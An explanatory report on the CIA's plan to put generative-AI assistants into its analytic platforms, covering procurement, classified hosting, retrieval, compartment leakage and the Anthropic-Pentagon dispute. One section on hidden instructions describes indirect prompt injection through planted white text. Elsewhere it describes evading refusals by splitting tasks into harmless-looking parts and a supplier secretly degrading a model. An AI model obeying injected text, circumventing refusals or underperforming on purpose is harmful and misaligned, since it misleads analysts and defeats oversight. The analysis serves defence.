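# The CIA's plan to put generative-AI co-workers in all its analytic platforms

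## What the CIA announced in April 2026

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), announced that the agency would build assistants he called "AI co-workers" into all the programs its analysts use. The assistants would use generative AI, software that writes text on request. The CIA is the main foreign intelligence service of the United States. Some of its officers recruit spies abroad, and its analysts use what those spies and other sources provide to explain to the president and other policymakers what foreign governments and armed groups are able and likely to do.

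Ellis was speaking in Washington at the first summit on AI and intelligence hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. He had been deputy director since 10 February 2025, and his earlier posts included general counsel of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications (CIA, 2025). The summit's programme, SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*, lists a moderator beside his name, so some of the reported remarks may come from a conversation on stage rather than a prepared text. SCSP's summary of the day, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, directs readers to videos on its YouTube channel, but most of the circulating quotations seem to come from two news reports.

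A Politico article, reposted by the blog Simple News Channel, quotes Ellis as saying that "within the next couple of years" the CIA would have "AI co-workers built into all of the agency's analytic platforms". He described them as "a kind of classified version of generative AI" that would help with basic tasks. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* has the same opening paragraphs as the repost, which is some evidence that the blog copied Politico accurately.

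An analytic platform is software that analysts use to search reporting, organise evidence, and write and coordinate assessments. Ellis referred to "all" of these platforms, so a chatbot that analysts open in a separate window, or a trial in one office, would not fulfil the plan.

According to Politico, he said the CIA was moving quickly because the White House was pressing federal agencies to adopt AI and because China had caught up in technology over the past five to ten years. SCSP's summary gives a third reason, which is to free officers from routine sifting of data so they have time for critical thinking, mentoring and difficult judgments.

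### The tasks he named

The other news report ran in Defense One as *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* and, at slightly greater length, in Government Executive under the same title. Both carry the same story, so they count as one source. It gives the most exact list of tasks. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". A key judgment is a main conclusion of an assessment, stated with its likelihood and the analysts' confidence in it. The tradecraft standards are the US intelligence community's written requirements for sound analysis, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

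Two more tasks appear only in the reporters' own words.

| Task | Who reports it | Ellis's words or a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting key judgments | Defense One; also Politico | Ellis's words in Defense One, paraphrase in Politico |
| Editing for clarity | Defense One | Ellis's words |
| Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards | Defense One | Ellis's words |
| Triage (sorting a large flow of information) and flagging trends | Defense One; Politico has trends only | Paraphrase in both |
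| Testing conclusions | Politico | Paraphrase |

"Testing conclusions" is the least well-supported item because it rests on one reporter's summary. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credits Politico, changed it to verifying findings. That is a stronger claim, since verifying a finding means establishing that it is true, while testing a conclusion can mean looking for weak points in the argument for it. Ellis does not promise verification in any direct quotation.

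A fourth account, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), is a blog post by a technologist who describes listening to the speech. According to the post, automated agents were already scanning large streams of data for the CIA and flagging odd patterns, whereas Defense One described this triage as something the tools would do in the future. The post's claim needs better support, partly because the post is careless with figures. It reports that the CIA doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, then lists the same change in a table as a 200 per cent increase, when a doubling is a 100 per cent increase.

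### Three claims with three dates

Ellis spoke about the past year, the next couple of years and the next decade, so his remarks do not describe an agency that already uses AI throughout its work.

The CIA reportedly had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, but accounts differ on their status. Defense One wrote that the agency "had" them, Politico that it "tested" them, and SCSP that it was "managing" them in April 2026. The difference matters because an agency may test a tool and then drop it. Politico gave processing large datasets and translating languages as examples of the projects. Nobody published a breakdown, so the figure shows wide experimentation but not how many projects reached analysts or involved drafting. Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

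Ellis gave a loose timeline for the co-workers: "the next couple of years". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) tightened this to "within two years", as did Legal Tech Monitor, while Defense One wrote "in coming years". Taken literally, Ellis's phrase means by April 2028, two years after the speech. It is fair to hold the agency to that date, with some allowance because Ellis did not set a firm deadline.

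The CIA's longest-range forecast is that within a decade, by about 2036, it will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers in charge of teams of AI agents. It concerns how the agency will be organised, and could prove right or wrong whether or not the co-workers arrive on time.

### From a raw report to a finished assessment

What a co-worker would take over depends on what analysts do. A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they have the agency collect information and work out what it means. Analysts do the second job.

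In a hypothetical case, an official in the defence ministry of country A tells a CIA officer that the minister has ordered fuel moved towards the border. The officer writes this up, and the agency circulates it with a description of how the source could know this and how reliable the source's earlier information proved to be. This is a raw report, a single piece of collected intelligence passed on without an overall assessment. It may be accurate and still mislead, since the fuel could be for an exercise.

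The analyst who covers country A finds the report on an analytic platform, next to satellite photographs of the depots, intercepted calls and the local press. She checks whether these sources are independent or all repeat the same rumour. She also looks for other explanations, and checks whether any evidence that should exist before an attack is missing. Then she drafts a conclusion, perhaps that A is unlikely to attack before the spring, a view she holds with moderate confidence. Directive 203 defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45 per cent, while "moderate confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Editors and supervisors question the draft, and in a step called coordination, analysts who cover neighbouring subjects comment on it, object or agree. Policymakers then receive a finished assessment, which states conclusions based on many sources.

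Ellis called the co-workers' tasks basic, though Politico's reporter wrote that they "span the core elements of intelligence analysis". "Basic" describes editing for clarity better than it describes drafting key judgments, because whoever drafts a key judgment has to choose a conclusion, a probability and a level of confidence. Ellis may have had in mind an analyst who has already made up her mind and wants help with the phrasing, as his assurance that the software won't do the thinking suggests. But his words would also cover a co-worker that reads the raw reports and proposes a conclusion, which the analyst then accepts, changes or rejects. How much the analyst's job changes depends mainly on which of these the CIA builds, and Ellis didn't specify that in his reported remarks.

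### What a language model does, and why it can fabricate

Generative AI for text rests on language models. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions. It works by prediction. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every possible next token how probable it is, given all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability that a model assigns to a whole passage of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

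P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that this product is high for text that people really wrote. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters approve or that pass automatic checks.

The prediction step does not require a sentence to be true. When the training text repeats a fact many thousands of times, as with the capital of France, the most probable continuation is usually correct. When a fact is rare or absent, the model still produces something, and it can give a plausible but wrong name, date or document number in the same fluent prose as a correct one. A statement or source that a language model makes up and presents as fact is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. Further training can teach a model to answer that it does not know, but it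 can also teach it to guess, if the grading gives credit for a lucky guess and none for answering that it does not know.

A model trained on public text contains nothing from last week's raw reports, so a CIA co-worker has to receive them when an analyst asks a question. The usual method is retrieval, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model so that it can base its answer on them and cite them. Retrieval makes the model less likely to make things up and gives the analyst sources to check, but errors remain possible. In the case of country A, a draft might mention "several sources" for the movement of fuel when there was one official, or leave out that the official had been wrong before. Either error would make the evidence look stronger than it is, and the sentence would still read well.

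### Earlier steps

The CIA had been working towards this for some years. Fortune's *US intelligence agencies using generative AI* (2024) recounts that, before the boom in generative AI, a Silicon Valley firm under contract used AI on unclassified data about the Chinese trade in illicit fentanyl. The firm found twice as many companies, and 400 per cent more people, engaged in illegal or suspicious activity than human analysts had found alone. The result helped make the case for AI among intelligence agencies, though the higher counts are an improvement only if the companies and people were correctly identified.

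In September 2023 Randy Nixon, then head of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects publicly available information, told Bloomberg that the agency was preparing a ChatGPT-style chatbot. Analysts across the US intelligence agencies would be able to ask it about public material and trace its answers to their sources. A year later CIA director William Burns and Richard Moore, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wrote in the Financial Times that both services were using generative AI for tasks such as summarising and finding key information in large amounts of data. Semafor mentioned this use in its report on Ellis's speech. The CIA also devoted a 2024 episode of its podcast to AI.

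By May 2025 the CIA's language had become more urgent. Lakshmi Raman, director of its Office of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference that AI was "a strategic necessity" and that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit it, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work* (2025).

The CIA was already using generative AI before April 2026. Its 2023 chatbot was for public information, and analysts could choose whether to consult it. In April, Ellis promised to put a classified system in every analytic platform, which analysts have to use anyway. This makes both the system's help and its errors matter more, because they will appear where analysts write their assessments.

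### What he left out, and what followed

The reports of the speech neither list the analytic platforms nor say how many there are, so an outsider cannot work out what share of them have a co-worker. Ellis named no models, though he said the CIA would not depend on a single company. The reports also give no budget and no measure of success, such as hours saved, the share of AI drafts that pass review, or the number of fabrications that reviewers catch. "Built into" could mean anything from a box for questions beside the text editor to a system that reads every raw report its user is cleared to see. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep some of this secret, especially the details of its platforms. It has less reason to withhold all measures of success, since a general figure on error rates would reveal little about sources or methods.

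Later public statements dealt mostly with the groundwork. On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, gave a speech that the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). He said that acquiring a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. The agency now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year, though he did not break down that figure, which covers technology of all kinds. At the old pace of 33 months, a product that the CIA set out to buy when Ellis spoke in April 2026 would have arrived in January 2029, well after his timetable of a couple of years had run out. At six months it would have arrived in October 2026, with time left to fit it into the platforms.

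He also described a "data sprint" to standardise data across the agency, connect its separate holdings and train officers to use the new capabilities. This may matter more for the co-workers than the choice of model, since the software can only retrieve reports it can find. In his text, Ratcliffe credits "widespread adoption of AI" with changing how the CIA works but does not mention the co-workers.

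Ellis discussed the subject again on 8 September 2026 at the Billington Cybersecurity Conference. Otto (2026), in *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reported him saying that AI can cut tasks from hundreds of hours to hours and that it helps analysts process large sets of intelligence and connect information. By then, more than 400 purchases had met the six-month target. Otto did not report which tasks Ellis meant, how anyone had compared the quality of the results, or how many platforms had a co-worker.

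Ratcliffe spoke about AI again on 5 December 2026, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. *CIA* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, reported that he compared the most advanced systems with nuclear weapons, warned about competition with China and said that final decisions must stay with people. Eight months into the timetable, the CIA's leaders had spoken publicly about faster purchasing, better data and time saved, but had given no figure for the co-workers in these appearances. The missing figure is weak evidence of delay, because an agency can install software on classified networks without telling anyone outside.

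## Installing language models on classified networks

When members of the public use a language model, their questions travel over the internet to a company's data centre. CIA analysts cannot send secret reports that way, so the agency has to run a copy of the model inside its own network. It has to buy the model, find servers for it, approve the system as secure, connect it to the agency's reports, decide who may see what through it and keep a record of its use. The agency has to repeat much of this work when a better model appears.

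### Buying the model

The CIA wants to complete most purchases within six months. They used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment. Director Ratcliffe said the whole process often took three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date, according to the CIA's text of his 30 June 2026 speech. With a three-year process, if the agency had chosen GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, analysts would have received it in about March 2026, after several newer generations of models had been released.

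The faster pace depends on a framework that the CIA (2026) announced on 9 February, with central vetting of suppliers and a simpler approval process for IT. Ratcliffe also described handing decisions to the people closest to the work, and a new Office of Corporate Partnerships that gives companies a single point of contact. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered all the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster.

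It is unclear whether the six months include the security assessment. Ratcliffe used the figure for acquisitions, but The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* treats it as replacing the whole process of nearly three years. The February announcement partly supports that reading, since it promised to shorten the time between defining a need and receiving permission to operate, but it gave no number. If a nine-month assessment still follows a six-month purchase, a model the CIA set out to buy in April 2026 would be ready in July 2027. That would leave nine months to build it into every platform before Ellis's "couple of years" ended.

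FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* credits the new framework with the nearly 400 acquisitions Ratcliffe counted over six months, but the CIA had announced the framework less than five months before his speech. Some of the acquisitions must therefore have started under the old rules or been unusually quick. At the same rate, the total should have passed 500 by 8 September, but Ellis put it at "more than 400" on that date. He may have been counting only the purchases that met the target.

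The agencies also increasingly pay for a capability that a contractor keeps up to date, instead of a product they maintain themselves, according to GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies 'Operate in the Gray' to Accelerate Acquisition*, which quotes the CIA's chief procurement officer. This suits language models, because any single model is likely to be outdated within months.

### Hosting it without the internet

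A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. It doesn't need the internet to answer, so a supplier can copy the weights onto servers in a network with no link to outside networks (an "air gap"), and the model will work much as it does elsewhere. But it can't search the web, and its developer can't monitor its use or correct it remotely.

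The agency can use language models on servers it does not own. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a separate cloud for Top Secret work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from about the start of 2025, announced that customers of that cloud could use a model from the AI company Anthropic. AWS promised not to keep customers' questions, use them to improve the models or pass them to the developer. Google also has an air-gapped cloud authorised for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*.

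At the summit where Ratcliffe spoke, AWS, which has long counted the CIA as a customer, offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available through October 2030, for moving work out of their own data centres. Amazon expects the CIA to seek to use the offer, FedScoop reported. Connecting a model to reports is easier when both are in the same cloud, but moving more data to AWS would make the CIA more dependent on one company for its servers, even if it uses models from several.

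The agency could also own a model outright. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an offer from the software company Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia that lets agencies run Nvidia's open models on their own isolated machines, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. No supplier could then take the model away, but the agency would have to do more of the upkeep itself, and open models are generally less capable than the best closed ones.

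### Security approval

Before a US intelligence agency lets a system hold secret reports, an official has to accept the risk. Intelligence Community Directive 503 requires the agency to examine the system's security before authorising it to operate. In January 2025 a service offering OpenAI's models was among 26 products that gained this authorisation for Top Secret work, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025).

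An AI co-worker built on an approved cloud service may still be unsafe, because it has its own links to reports, drafts and user accounts, and data could escape through any of them. Security approval also does not mean that the co-worker's answers are true, since a secure system can still fabricate information.

Ratcliffe told the summit that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. That approach is reasonable for a tool that edits prose, since an analyst can undo a bad edit. It is harder to defend for decisions about access to secret reports, because the CIA cannot reverse the disclosure once someone has read a source's name.

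### What other agencies have installed

The best-documented deployments are at the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the War Department. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had worked with Palantir and AWS to put its Claude models into classified military and intelligence systems. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the department turned to other suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

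Their agreements, announced on 1 May 2026, cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold data classified as secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, a semi-official label for those with the most sensitive material. Some of the companies were still finalising details then, and the department did not say when the models would be available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

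By September the department had completed about 90 per cent of its move away from Anthropic on classified systems, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a model on classified networks within months, but weaker evidence that the replacements work as well. Michael said that users of Maven, a Palantir system, much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he was defending his own department's decision and cited no tests.

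The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company. By late June, parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An office that relies on a model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

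The Pentagon's agreements do not cover the CIA, which is a separate agency. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company's February 2026 agreement also did not cover the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. But suppliers have already put advanced commercial models on Top Secret networks, so this part of Ellis's plan needs no technical breakthrough.

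Building a model into other software is harder than installing it. The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months. Yet one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, which lets other programs call a model, that it could not work inside an email inbox, and that users could not build agents. The last complaint seems to conflict with the department's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, unless the official meant agents that can act in other programs. This is one person's account of an unclassified system, but it is directly relevant to the CIA's plan because an analytic platform needs something like an API to include an AI co-worker.

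### Connecting the model to the agency's reports

Retrieval usually supplies the model with the agency's reports in these steps:

1. Software splits each report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A second, smaller model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software stores the embedding in an index with the passage's date, source and access markings.
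3. When an analyst asks a question, the same small model turns the question into an embedding too.
4. The software compares the question with the stored passages and picks the closest, perhaps 20 of them.
5. It gives those passages to the language model, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For a question *q* and a passage *d*:

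similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is near 1 when the two lists point in almost the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. An analyst who asks about fuel moving towards country A's border can therefore find a report about "diesel deliveries to the northern depots", although the question and the report share hardly any words. But if a report refers to the depots only by a code name, its similarity may be too low to reach the top 20, and the model will write its answer without it.

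The AWS launch included an embedding model, but the company's ready-made retrieval service was not yet available, so early customers had to assemble the retrieval steps themselves. By April 2026, Google's Impact Level 6 authorisation covered a document-search service, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

Ratcliffe's reorganisation matters most at the installation stage. The CIA turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which no longer handles offensive hacking or open sources and concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. AI co-workers need those services, so the new directorate will probably host the models and prepare the data. Combining these jobs should reduce handovers between offices, but if the directorate also carries out the security assessments, it will be reviewing its own work.

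The "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data has the same purpose. If one database records when an event happened and another records only when someone reported it, an AI co-worker asked for last week's movements would mix those that happened last week with those reported last week. Similarly, if one system keeps access markings in a separate field and another has them only in the text at the top of the page, software that reads only the field would treat the second system's reports as unmarked and might show them to anyone.

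### The compartment problem

A Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything that is Top Secret. The agency keeps its most sensitive information in compartments, each open only to people specifically approved for it. Reports from the official in country A's defence ministry might be kept in one, because a careless reader could get him killed.

Suppose that an energy-markets analyst outside that compartment asks why country A is buying so much diesel. A co-worker that can search everything will find the official's report and may answer that the minister has ordered fuel moved towards the border. The analyst would then have learned the secret without opening the document, and could guess that the CIA has a source close to the minister. Leaving out the citation would not help much, and even a refusal to answer would suggest that there was something to hide.

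Instructing the model not to reveal restricted text is a weak protection. The model produces probable text, and an unexpectedly worded question may draw out what a direct one does not. It is safer to keep the restricted text from reaching the model at all.

The most practical remedy is for the software to work out which passages an analyst may read before retrieval, and search only those. If this filter works and the model has learned nothing secret in training, the answer can't contain a restricted passage. If the software instead picks the 20 best passages from the whole collection and then removes 17 that the analyst may not see, her answer is based on only three and misses useful passages that ranked just below the top 20. She may also infer from the gap that a lot of restricted reporting exists on her subject.

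Filtering depends on accurate markings and up-to-date lists of who may read what. Two analysts can also get different answers to the same question, which makes it harder for one to check the other's draft. The energy analyst might write that the diesel is for the harvest, and her co-worker would find nothing to contradict her. Analysts already face this limit when they search by hand, but a fluent answer makes it easier to forget. A draft also has to carry the markings of every passage it draws on, or a colleague could open the file and read secrets they aren't cleared to see.

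Running a separate copy of the whole system for each compartment, with its own index and servers, is more secure because a fault in one filter cannot expose everything. However, the agency has to buy more hardware and approve, monitor and update every copy. An analyst with access to several compartments would have to ask each copy the same question and combine the answers herself, or the agency would need further copies for combinations of compartments. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations, though few would match the access of real people.

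Neither arrangement works if the model has learned the secrets during training. Training spreads a document's contents across billions of numbers, and there is no dependable way to hide them from some users or remove them later. It is safest to assume that a model contains everything in its training data, and to keep restricted reports out of that data. Microsoft's Top Secret service trains models on a customer's material only if the customer chooses. A model that isn't trained on restricted reports won't pick up the agency's vocabulary and habits from them, so the platform has to supply that background with each question. The offer from Palantir and Nvidia would suit material that every user may read.

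The CIA has not disclosed which arrangement it uses. A sensible combination would be filtering for most reports, separate copies of the model for the few most dangerous compartments, and no training on either.

### Keeping records and changing models

A useful log records who asked what and when, which passages the software retrieved, which version of the model answered and what it wrote. A supervisor can use it to trace a false sentence to a bad report or a fabrication, and investigators can use it to notice an employee who keeps asking about operations unrelated to his job. AWS promises not to keep customers' questions, so an agency using its service has to arrange such a log itself. The log is one of the agency's most sensitive files because it shows what every analyst is working on and may repeat restricted passages, so it needs the same compartments as the reports.

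A model on an air-gapped network stays the same until someone installs a new one. Suppliers have become faster at providing new models. Microsoft gained authorisation to offer OpenAI's GPT-4o for Top Secret work in January 2025, about eight months after the model's public release. A year later, the delay for GPT-5.2 was about five weeks, judging by the date of Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). GPT-5.6 reached Azure Government, a separate cloud from the Secret and Top Secret ones, in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

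After a new model becomes available in the cloud, the CIA has to repeat its tests on every platform, because the model may respond differently to the same instructions. If the embedding model also changes, the software has to reprocess every stored passage, because the lists of numbers that different embedding models produce are not comparable.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to influence the model. A language model receives the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. Developers mark which part is the instruction and train the model to follow only that part, but nothing in the prediction step guarantees that it will. The model may therefore follow an order that appears in a retrieved passage, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection.

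The CIA deliberately collects hostile documents, whereas an ordinary company can try to keep them out of its systems. If Country A's security service expects the agency to steal a memo, it could add a line in tiny white type instructing any AI that reads the memo to describe the fuel movements as a routine exercise. A human reader would see an ordinary memo. This differs from planting false information, because every visible statement in the memo could be true.

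An air gap limits the damage because the model cannot send secrets to a server abroad, but it does not prevent distorted summaries. The danger grows with what the co-worker can do. One that only writes text for an analyst can mislead her, while an agent that can also send messages or edit files could copy restricted material to the wrong people inside the network. The CIA can strip out invisible text, scan documents for phrases that look like commands, and require approval before the co-worker acts. The first two measures will miss some attacks, and requiring approval takes up some of the time the co-worker saves.

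### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 reporters revealed that hackers had broken into an unclassified system for analysing open sources. The breach affected at least the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that The Straits Times published as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). People familiar with the matter believed the intruders had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. Investigators did not know who was responsible. Some early signs pointed to China, but the use of Artex is weak evidence for that because the tool has been publicly available since July.

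*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the hack involved no classified networks or information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person who gave a similar assurance and added that the disruption was over. But these accounts come from unnamed people, some of them officials with an interest in calming the public, and the CIA declined to comment to Starks.

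The breach is poor evidence about the security of classified systems. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that a system for open sources has to stay connected to the internet to do its job. An air gap removes the route that hackers normally use. But the hackers' failure to reach a classified system through an exposed one doesn't prove that the classified system is secure, and an air gap doesn't protect against an employee with a password.

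Bernstein also points out that an intruder who can see analysts' searches learns what interests the United States and what it has overlooked, without opening a classified file. Questions to an AI co-worker would reveal more than search terms do, because analysts explain what they want and may paste in their drafts.

Open-source material also feeds into classified work. An intruder who could alter documents in the open-source system might plant hidden instructions that someone later carries across the air gap. Nothing in the reporting suggests that this happened in November. The CIA would still be wise to treat documents from that system as untrusted when it loads them into a classified index.

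Classified networks can also fail without an attacker. The week before the breach became public, the NSA's internal classified network was down for days, and officials said a cyberattack was not the cause. If the CIA puts an AI co-worker in every analytic platform, analysts will need to be able to keep writing when the model is unavailable.

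## Who sets the terms: the CIA or its AI suppliers

The CIA's AI co-workers will almost certainly run on the most capable language models, which a handful of private companies train. Those companies hardly need the agency's money. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, according to Reuters. By early April 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, The Next Web reported. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole sum within a year, the contract would have made up less than 1 per cent of that revenue. A supplier with so much other revenue can reject a government's terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

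Ellis gave his speech six weeks later. He did not name Anthropic, but Defense One reported him saying that "the whims of a single company" must not limit how the CIA uses AI, and that the agency wanted to buy from several. In the longer version that Legal Tech Monitor quotes, he also warned against "the trap of thinking that a single company possesses a significant advantage". He was making two claims, that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought, and that rival models are good enough for the CIA to switch suppliers. The co-worker plan depends more on the second claim, because the first is of little use if the CIA has no other supplier.

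### Contract terms and trained refusals

A supplier's contract can bar the agency from using the model for certain purposes, and if the agency breaks those terms, the company can sue or stop supplying it. If the model runs behind an air gap, the company would learn of a breach only from the agency itself or from a leak. The company's main leverage is that it can withhold newer models, though the agency would keep the working one it already has.

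A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests by giving it examples and rewarding it for declining them. The resulting tendency is part of the model's weights, so every copy has it and it works without anyone monitoring its use. But the model has only the text it is given, so it cannot check who is asking or under what authority. An analyst may need to ask how a militia might arm a commercial drone as part of her job, but her question looks much like one the militia would ask. The model may refuse her but help someone who has split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

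Suppliers can adjust these refusals for a government customer. The Pentagon used a version of Claude modified for classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

If a supplier trained a model to do some kinds of work badly without any sign of it, that would be worse than an open refusal, which is easy to notice. The danger would come with an update, which the CIA can test before installing. Such tests will find open refusals quickly but are much less likely to find a small, deliberate loss of quality on one subject.

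### The dispute with Anthropic

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Pentagon officials told the New York Times that the company once presented 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of talks reduced them to two. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human control.

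In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, according to a summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept similar terms for uses that included intelligence collection, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to answer. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", PBS reported.

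On 27 February President Trump wrote on social media that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to comply, according to Fortune. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a product from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Amodei argued that the government normally reserves the label for foreign adversaries. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

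Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over both. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban on Claude. On 8 April, the day before Ellis spoke, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under the other law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic could therefore sell to the rest of the government but not to the Pentagon.

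The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after designating it, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

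Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "(and others)" almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The "others" are presumably the heads of other agencies, including the CIA's director. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is weak evidence. Until the full court acts, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work.

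### Whether the order reached the CIA

The Pentagon's designation does not bind the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department. Defence contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers, according to MeriTalk, so the Pentagon and the CIA can share a contractor that uses it.

The president's order covered the CIA on its face, because "EVERY Federal Agency" leaves no exception for intelligence. What the agency did in response is less clear. AWS had offered Claude in its Top Secret cloud since about the start of 2025, so the CIA could get the model, but that does not prove that it used Claude or had anything to remove. Some other agencies dropped Claude within hours, while the chief information officer of one told Reuters that it planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

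The order no longer operates as a general ban. The March injunction blocked its enforcement, and in October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government and had dropped Claude in February, agreed on a 40 per cent discount for agencies that buy it. The government is unlikely to have negotiated a discount on a product it still banned. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use by federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, though this is the company's own figure. The order's formal status is less clear, because Lin's August ruling, as Axios reported it, concerned the Pentagon's designation.

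The National Security Agency obtained an exception even though it is part of the Defense Department. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved Anthropic's continued supply of Claude to the agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises a New York Times report. The CIA is further from Hegseth's authority, so it can probably buy Claude if it wants to.

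### The arguments over lawful use

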